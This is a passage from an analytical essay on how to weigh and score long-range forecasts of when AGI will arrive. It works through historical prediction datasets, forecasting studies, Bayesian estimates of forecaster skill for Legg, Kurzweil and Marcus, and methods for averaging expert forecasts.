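Legg, an AGI researcher, and Kurzweil, a futurist, also each named a year close to his group's median. If AGI researchers are right more often than other AI researchers, that favours Legg's date. But optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research, in which case AGI researchers' agreement reflects who joined the field.

The cluster at 16 to 25 years is more relevant to unrevised dates. One cynical explanation for it is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Legg's 2009 prediction fell inside the cluster, at 16 to 19 years ahead. But a forecaster with that motive would by now have moved the date to the 2040s or early 2050s. Legg has risked embarrassment by keeping 2028, so the motive doesn't explain why he hasn't revised his prediction.

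### What the re-analysis changed

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, survey results, predictions that weren't about general AI, and repeat predictions by one person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, for a final total of 65. The median stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's coding. AI Impacts also recoded each statement by the earliest year in which it implied that AI was more likely than not, and this moved the median to 2037. Changing the coding rule therefore affected the median more than removing about a third of the data.

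AI Impacts then compared the public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. This is probably because people with something exciting to say are more willing to publish a prediction, whereas surveys also include people who would have kept quiet. Legg and Kurzweil both volunteered their dates, so an observer could allow for this bias by starting from a date some years later than 2028 or 2029. However, the gap varied between surveys, and in one survey of AGI researchers the date was two years earlier than in their public statements.

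The predictions are also not all independent. Muehlhauser found that three groups made about 70% of the individual forecasts: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, who included Legg. The collection also covers only a small part of the public record. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions of varying quality by 2018.

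Armstrong and Sotala had also noticed that the 15 predictions already proved wrong had the same spread of time horizons as the whole collection. They took this as a sign that newer predictions shared the old faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* showed why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. Ten-year predictions make up half of those six but only a third of all nine. When forecasting habits stay the same, failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the rest, so matching horizons imply that habits have changed.

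Predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions of time to AI, but all six made before 1980 gave times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. Extreme optimism seems to have been limited mainly to the first generation of forecasters.

### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive in the last years of their own expected lifetimes. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea came from Pattie Maes of MIT, who reportedly found that the years in which people expected to copy their minds into computers matched the years in which they would turn seventy, though nobody kept the data.

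If forecasters tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, as the Maes-Garreau law claims, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten. But in AI Impacts' data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala tested the law differently and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

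Kurzweil's prediction fits the pattern, since he was born in 1948 and will turn 81 in 2029. But more than a fifth of the predictions fit it, so the match is little reason to suspect him of wishful thinking. Legg's prediction doesn't fit, because he was in his thirties when he published it. AI Impacts adds that the law may still apply to predictions about copying minds, because that could save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

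### Forecasts checked after 25 years

The nuclear study had both probabilities and successes, while the AI collections contain few probabilities and no successes. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the chance of each event within 5, 10 and 25 years. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group also forecast whether various borders would change by secession, force or negotiation, and nine of them specialised in that subject. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

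| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Forecasts got less accurate as the time horizon grew, but even at 25 years both specialists and generalists did better than the assumption that nothing would change. Nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

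Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a secession. AGI is also a feat of engineering, but nobody in 1999 or 2009 knew how to build one. Forecasters in 1988 had to judge which governments would build a bomb by methods that were already well known. The specialists' success is therefore weak support for trusting an AI specialist's date.

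The study lists small samples, a crude measure of expertise and rushed answers among its faults, with participants judging about one country a minute. The probability scale moved in steps of ten points, and 65% of all answers were zero. The nuclear result depends entirely on three countries. The subjects were slow-changing ones, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance, and the study acknowledges that this meant "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". In 2015 Tetlock had written that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". Despite their limits, the new results are some evidence that people can.

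### How a small yearly risk adds up

A long forecast has to combine the chances of many years. If an event has a chance *f* each year and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which becomes 63.4% over a century. It is a mistake to add the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or to average them, which gives 1%.

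The forecasters mostly knew that a longer period means more risk. Their 25-year estimates were on average 8 percentage points higher than their 10-year estimates. But when their five-year estimate was 10% or more, their estimates for longer periods usually rose less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war show the difference well. Generalists gave an average of 13% for the next ten years, which should compound to about 75% over a century, but they said 42%. Specialists gave 5% for ten years, which should compound to 40%, and they said 40%. (Compounding an average is only approximate, and the yearly risk needn't stay constant.)

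An observer can use the formula to check any AI forecast that gives several dates. Legg's 2011 answers (10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050) imply that the yearly chance of AI arriving, if it hasn't already, is about 1.5% until 2018, about 6% from 2018 to 2028 and about 7% afterwards. A rising yearly chance makes sense for a technology that people are steadily improving, so Legg's answers pass this check.

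Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 10% chance within five years and 15% within 25. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the 25-year figure would be 41%. To defend 15%, the sceptic has to believe that the yearly chance will fall from about 2% to 0.3% after the first five years. The sceptic could have a reason to believe this, such as an expected collapse in investment, but may simply have set the second number too close to the first.

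### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Forecasts from 47 participants on two subjects are a small base for conclusions about long-range forecasting. In 2019 Muehlhauser reviewed the older studies for Open Philanthropy, hoping to find a larger base, and reported that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, and the actual level was about 370. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

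The forecasts that can be checked have other faults. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. There was usually no simple baseline to show whether the questions were easy. Few organisations planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to take care.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study, which a researcher named Mullins completed in 2018. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. This lets graders call a forecast approximately right, but it can produce strange grades. For example, Brooks stated that a dog-like robot will come no earlier than 2048. If the study had included that statement and the robot came in 2080, the method could mark him as 32 years off even though he was right. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major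 conclusions from the study, though others could regrade its forecasts by better rules.

Legg's 2011 forecast, with its dates and probabilities, avoids several of these faults, while Kurzweil's single year resembles the forecasts that defeated Muehlhauser.

### What carries over to AGI

No single correction fits the record of AI forecasts. The first generation of forecasters expected human-level AI far too soon, while recent forecasters have often expected advances too late. For example, researchers expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a kind of mathematical problem, and it solved one in 2026. Adding twenty years to every date would have made early forecasts such as Simon's more accurate but made the recent ones worse.

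The forecasts that proved too late were about particular tasks, while those that proved too early were about human-level AI as a whole. We can tell that an AGI prediction was too early once its date passes without AGI, but we can't tell that one was too late until AGI exists. So the only errors we can observe in AGI dates today are predictions that were too early, and anyone who corrects for them will push every date later, even if forecasters are now predicting dates that are too late.

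Armstrong and Sotala offer a better way to choose a comparison class. They distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala accept that the steady growth of computing power is an example of grind, but say that anyone who predicts AI from it must first show that no new insight is needed. Kurzweil and Legg both relied heavily on computing power, so this is the step to examine in their arguments. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight that nobody could schedule was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI solved a problem on a similar scale in September 2026, so computing power can evidently supply some of what used to count as insight. It is therefore easier than it was in 2012 to defend the claim that AI needs no new insight.

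A sceptic who dismisses an unprecedented event looks accurate until it happens. The nuclear specialists thought war less likely than the generalists did, and they scored better because no war came, at 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the order reversed, with the specialists at 0.85 and the generalists at 0.73. Similarly, someone who has always given AGI almost no chance improves their score every year that passes without it, but could lose the whole advantage in a single year if AGI arrives.

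## Allowing for luck and deciding how much weight to give

Many people have predicted when AGI will arrive, and journalists quote the ones whose dates now look good. If AI progress had stalled in 2015, journalists would probably be quoting someone who had predicted 2070. Before crediting Legg or Kurzweil with foresight, an observer should estimate how many predictions would look good by luck alone.

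### How many hits to expect by chance

Suppose 50 forecasters each predict the year AGI will arrive, their predictions are spread evenly over a 30-year period, and AGI arrives near the middle of it. If a forecast counts as a hit when AGI arrives within a five-year window centred on the predicted year, about eight of the 50 will be hits (50 × 5 ÷ 30), even if none of the forecasters has any skill.

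Now suppose that five of the 50 forecasters are skilled and hit half the time, while the other 45 still hit one time in six. On average, the skilled forecasters produce 2.5 hits and the others produce 7.5, so a hit raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to 25%. A miss lowers it to about 6%. In odds form, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 3 (one half divided by one sixth), which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9.

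The 25% chance of skill after a hit stays the same if the press interviews only people who scored a hit, because the calculation already applies to those people. It falls if someone picks the best of several predictions by one person. With three independent predictions each, an unskilled forecaster has a 42% chance of at least one hit and a skilled one has an 88% chance. A skilled forecaster is then only 2.1 times as likely to have a hit, and the chance of skill after a hit drops to 19%. Legg gave both a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, so an observer has to decide before AGI arrives which one to score.

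The same arithmetic explains how Paul the octopus picked eight winners in a row at the 2010 football World Cup. Gardner points out in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* that a coin has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that. If a thousand pundits tossed coins, about four would therefore have perfect records.

Knowing that examples were selected doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by them. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed participants successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still shifted their beliefs and bets. Lists of failed AI predictions mislead readers in the opposite direction because they leave out the forecasts that did well.

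Legg and Kurzweil don't have a hit yet. If an observer thinks a predicted date has an even chance of being a hit, the chance that the forecaster has skill is halfway between 25% and 6%, or about 16%.

### Why a correct bold prediction can be a bad sign

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that people who correctly predict an extreme event may be worse forecasters than people who don't. They derived this from a formal model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists.

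About 50 economists answer the survey every six months, forecasting growth, unemployment, inflation and similar figures. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were worse forecasters overall. The economist with the highest number of correct extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". The correlation between success at predicting extreme outcomes and average error was 0.53, according to a critical review on the investment site Daily Speculations.

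One of the economists, Sung Won Sohn, came first for 2005 after correctly predicting high inflation. He had visited a company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough and concluded that people had money to spend. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55. Nouriel Roubini is a more famous case. In 2006 he predicted the American housing crash and recession. But Keohane reports that in early 2009 Roubini expected oil to stay below $40 a barrel all year and the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600. Oil ended the year just under $80 and the index above 1,115.

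Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that forecasters who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions. To see how much overreacting can hurt accuracy, suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each forecaster gets a reading of the outcome with a random error that has the same spread. The best forecast is half the reading, because on average half of any reading is error. Its average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for a forecaster who overreacts by reporting the whole reading.

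Now suppose the outcome is 2.5, which is very unusual. The careful forecaster predicts a value above 2 only if the reading is above 4, which has a 7% chance of happening. The overreacting forecaster does so if the reading is above 2, which has a 69% chance. So someone who judged the two by this event would probably pick the worse forecaster.

Daily Speculations objects that three years is a short period, that the measure of success is unusual, and that forecasters who make many extreme calls will have larger errors. The short period does make the 0.53 uncertain. The point about extreme calls is Denrell and Fang's own explanation, so it doesn't count against them. In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That depends on how rare skill is. Among the 50 forecasters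 above, a second independent hit would raise the chance of skill to 50%.

Legg's and Kurzweil's dates were extreme when they first gave them, so Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to check their other predictions before being impressed if AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029. But a forecast's distance from the consensus suggests overreaction only if the consensus is roughly right. Todd found that almost everyone had recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

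### What a stated mechanism adds

A hit is stronger evidence of skill if the forecaster explained in advance why AGI would arrive then and what should happen on the way. Suppose the explanation implied three interim results, and that a skilled forecaster gets each one right 60% of the time and an unskilled one 30%. Each success then has a ratio of 2 and each failure a ratio of 0.57, so two successes and a failure have a combined ratio of 2.3. Together with the ratio of 3 for the hit, this raises the chance that the forecaster is skilled from 10% to 43%. The hit alone would raise it to 25%.

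This works only if the interim results could have failed separately. If all three depended on faster chips, they count as closer to one success than three. The mechanism also has to imply something that rival forecasters didn't expect, and Kurzweil's mechanism, the growth of computing power, did not.

The *AI 2027* scenario is a good example of a forecast with a mechanism. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they filled it with falsifiable predictions, and found that most of the qualitative ones were on pace but the measurable ones were behind. Because the forecast gives more than a date, readers will be able to see which part of its argument failed if AGI comes later than the scenario implied.

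### Combining the evidence in odds form

The observer can now put the results of the earlier steps together. "Skilled" here means that the expert's forecast of AGI deserves much more weight than a typical well-informed person's. The calculation is

final odds of skill = starting odds × ratio for the record × ratio for the movement × ratio for the reasons × ratio for the interim claims

Each ratio compares a skilled expert with an unskilled one, so a ratio above 1 counts in the expert's favour.

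The starting odds come from the record of long-range forecasts. Nuclear specialists did well over 25 years, but nobody has yet been right about AGI. A study of Bloomberg surveys, quoted in Trading Game's *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, found very little sign of superior skill among economists after controlling for luck. A starting chance of 10% seems reasonable, though 5% or 20% would be easy to defend.

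The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. An expert who is very sure of a date will seldom change it, so once the observer has counted the confidence, the stability adds almost nothing. If the observer wrongly gives confidence and stability a likelihood ratio of 2 each, the chance of skill rises from 10% to 31%, when it should have risen to 18%.

Here the observer also uses one ratio for both the date's movement and the comparison with other forecasters. The observer already uses other people's revisions to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to keep the date unchanged, so giving those revisions a separate ratio would count the same evidence twice.

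A third kind of double counting, which is harder to notice, is treating one's own opinion as evidence for itself. An observer who already expects AGI by 2029 may credit Kurzweil with skill because his date looks right, and then become more confident in 2029 because Kurzweil seems skilled. The ratios below therefore leave out how plausible the dates look today.

### Worked verdicts for Legg, Kurzweil and Marcus

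Marcus is the sceptic here because his prediction is about AGI by 2029, while Brooks's predictions are about robots. The ratios are judgements, with the range a reasonable observer might choose in brackets.

| Step | Legg | Kurzweil | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the prediction | 1.5 (1.2–2) | 1 (0.7–1.3) | 1.5 (1.2–2) |
| Movement, judged partly by other forecasters' revisions | 1.2 (0.8–1.5) | 1 (0.8–1.3) | 0.6 (0.4–0.9) |
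| Reasons for not revising | 0.8 (0.5–1) | 0.7 (0.5–1) | 1.2 (0.9–1.5) |
| Interim claims | 2 (1.2–3) | 1.5 (0.8–2.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) |
| Product | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| Chance of skill, starting from 10% | 24% (6–50%) | 10% (2–32%) | 6% (1–19%) |

Legg deserves credit for publishing a range early and for making a specific, if late, prediction about proto-AGI, but he would deserve more if he had named a research result that would change his date. Staying at 50% is a plausible response to the evidence since 2023, so his unchanged estimate counts slightly in his favour.

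Kurzweil ends up with almost the same credibility he started with. In Armstrong's view, Kurzweil's dated predictions did better than chance, but he loses most of that credit because he graded himself generously and didn't say what would change his mind.

Marcus earns a good ratio for naming exact tests. He loses more than he gains there for dismissing the forecast that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem, although one miss is a small sample. His ratio of 0.6 for movement is based on the assumption that he still holds the view he stated in June 2024 and hasn't responded to the software results of 2026. If he has responded to them, the ratio should be about 1 and his chance of skill about 9%.

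The ranges overlap a good deal, so the order of the three isn't certain. The ends of each range are also unlikely, since every ratio would have to be at its lowest or highest at once. Changing one input at a time, as in this table for Legg, is more useful.

| Input changed | From | To | Legg's chance of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 5% | 20% | 13–42% |
| Interim claims | 1.2 | 3 | 16–32% |
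| Reasons | 0.5 | 1 | 17–29% |
| Movement | 0.8 | 1.5 | 18–29% |
| Record | 1.2 | 2 | 20–30% |

The starting chance matters most but has the least evidence behind it. Of the inputs an observer can investigate, interim claims matter most, so finding and grading more of Legg's old predictions would be more useful than another interview about 2028.

### Changing one's own forecast

An observer can turn the chance of skill into a weight and average the expert's forecast with their own:

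new forecast = (1 − weight) × own forecast + weight × expert's forecast

For example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2029 and an expert thinks there is a 50% chance. If the observer gives the expert's estimate a weight of 0.2, the observer's new estimate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%.

One simple way to choose the weight is to take the weight an expert known to be skilled would deserve and multiply it by the chance that this expert is skilled. The next table uses a weight of 0.8 for a skilled expert and zero for an unskilled one. It takes "by 2029" to mean by the start of that year, which is Legg's deadline and one way to read Kurzweil's and Marcus's. Kurzweil and Marcus have given no probabilities, so the 70% for Kurzweil and 5% for Marcus are guesses.

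| Expert | Expert's forecast | Weight | Observer moves from 30% to | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 50% | 0.19 | 34% | 31–38% |
| Kurzweil | 70% | 0.08 | 33% | 31–40% |
| Marcus | 5% | 0.05 | 29% | 26–30% |

Applying all three weights together gives 36%. But Legg formed his view by reading Kurzweil, so they shouldn't each get full weight. If the two share Legg's weight of 0.19, the result is about 35%.

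These changes are small considering how much attention the two dates receive. The observer's starting forecast matters much more. With Legg's weight of 0.19, someone who starts at 10% ends at 18%, and someone who starts at 30% ends at 34%.

### When averaging gives the wrong answer

Averaging counts the expert twice if the observer's forecast already includes the expert's. Suppose an observer started at 25%, read an article that quoted Legg, and moved to 30% by giving him a weight of 0.2. Averaging again with the same weight gives 34% and raises Legg's total weight to 0.36. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that this happens across the whole field. Few people seemed to have formed an independent view, so everyone might be updating on everyone else when all the knowledge came from the same ten people or so. Clarke worried that this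 would make people overconfident.

Averaging can also move a forecast too little. Suppose two people both start at 10%, then find separate evidence, and one reaches 30% and the other 50%. The likelihood ratios of their evidence are about 3.9 and 9. Together, the evidence justifies a probability of 79%, which is higher than any average of 30% and 50%. This is an extreme case, because AI forecasters mostly read the same results. But Legg works at Google DeepMind and may know about unreleased systems. If he told an observer that such a system had changed his forecast, the observer should treat that as new evidence and could reasonably move well past 34%.

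It is meaningless to average two forecasts of different events, such as a 30% chance of an AI that can do every office job and Legg's 50% chance of minimal AGI.

Averaging related forecasts separately causes a subtler problem. Suppose one expert thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2029 and, if it does, a 10% chance of replacing accountants by 2035. Another expert puts those chances at 10% and 90%. Counting only the risk from AGI, the experts give accountants an 8% and a 9% chance of being replaced. But averaging their answers to each question first gives 45% and 50%, which multiply to 22.5%. A student choosing a career should average the experts' final answers instead.

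### How far to defer to an expert at all

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) asked how much weight a famous expert's probabilities deserve. Yudkowsky had become almost certain that AI would kill everyone, and Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for him. Garfinkel listed earlier predictions that had failed. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected dangerous nanotechnology by 2010, and in 2001 he thought his small team would probably build an AI beyond human ability around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time.

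Garfinkel openly chose the worst examples for his essay, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly weighed these failures against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. The essay is about the risk from AI, not when it will arrive, but an observer must also decide how much weight to give Kurzweil, another pioneer with a mixed record.

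In a reply, Richard Ngo argued that anyone who makes bold claims in a new field will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better only because they never made any. He thought pioneers are valuable mainly because they show which ideas to take seriously. Ngo therefore preferred to correct Yudkowsky's overconfidence first and then give him substantial weight. In one of his examples, Ngo reduces Yudkowsky's 90% probability for a claim to 45%. He then gives that figure a weight of 0.3 and everyone else's estimate of 10% a weight of 0.7, which produces about 20%.

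Rohin Shah answered that exact probabilities matter to people who must decide now, such as funders choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing pandemics matters in only one case in 10,000, compared with one in two if the probability is 50%.

Ngo also suggested judging experts by the quality of their advice. His example was an imaginary Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power drives AI but believes that nobody can influence the future, which makes his advice useless. Shah agreed in principle but thought this standard was very hard to apply, because people state many beliefs that we can check but give little advice whose results we can see.

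Shah's position fits timeline predictions better, because "2029" is useful only as a number, but Ngo is right about the argument behind it. Kurzweil deserves credit for taking the growth of computing power seriously before most people did, and his argument is worth studying even for an observer who gives his date a weight of 0.08.

Garfinkel drew a similar distinction in his later reflections. He would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, but noted that "one way to be early is to simply be excessively confident". He added that we have less evidence that a pioneer is open-minded than we have for someone who was dismissive at first and then changed their mind. His example was Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who publicly doubted the risk from AI, later accepted it, and wrote an account of why he had been wrong. By that standard, people who moved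 towards Kurzweil's date have shown an open-mindedness that Kurzweil hasn't had occasion to show.

An observer with no forecast of their own can start from the average view of informed people, which Garfinkel considered a better default than following one person's view. He warned that people who choose to study AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Similarly, people who study AGI may expect it unusually soon.

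### What to do when the date passes

The observer should decide how to score a prediction before its date arrives. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives an example that nobody will be able to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes nine predictions for the following year, and the last is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. The report is otherwise careful about grading. It graded its previous ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, and when a prediction had several conditions, it judged all of them, not just the easiest.

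People already disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and even Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis could come to disagree. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI. If the test requires original physics, as its name suggests, an AI could meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI and still fail Hassabis's test. The observer should therefore score each forecast by its own definition, using Legg's search for a task the AI fails to judge his date and the five tests to judge Marcus's.

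The observer can then update the chance that the expert is skilled. The update uses a ratio, which is the probability the expert gave to what happened divided by the probability a typical informed person gave it. This table uses the illustrative forecasts from above and assumes the typical person gave a probability of 30%.

| Expert | Chance of skill now | If AGI arrives by the deadline | If it doesn't |
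|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 24% | 35% | 19% |
| Kurzweil | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Marcus | 6% | 1% | 8% |

Legg would lose the smallest share of his credibility if he were wrong, because he gave only a 50% chance. Marcus would gain little from being right, since most people already thought AGI by 2029 unlikely, but he would lose most of his credibility if he were wrong. If judges disagree about whether AGI has arrived, the observer can average the two results, weighted by how likely each is. With a 60% chance that AGI has arrived, Kurzweil's figure would be about 15%.

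Experts whose predictions fail often say they were wrong only about the timing. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's apocalyptic predictions about population growth failed repeatedly over nearly 60 years, yet his New York Times obituary called them "premature", as HumbleDollar complains.

A near miss can still be some evidence of skill if the observer fixes the margin in advance. If AGI arrives in 2031, a five-year window set beforehand would count Kurzweil's 2029 as a hit. Widening the window to ten years once AGI has arrived would be unfair to everyone who missed by a little more. It would also double the number of hits by chance, from about eight in 50 to about 17 in 50. Even if skilled forecasters hit the wider window 65% of the time, a hit would then raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled from 10% to only 18%.

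Experts may also name a new date after the old one passes, and sometimes the original forecast justifies the change. Legg's curve from December 2011 gives a median of 2032 if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, so his own forecast would require him to move to 2032. If Kurzweil moves to 2032, he will have no published curve to justify the change, so the observer should record a miss for 2029 and treat 2032 as a new prediction. The same applies to sceptics. If AI passes three of Marcus's tests by 2029 and he proposes harder ones, his original prediction will still have been wrong, however reasonable the new tests are.
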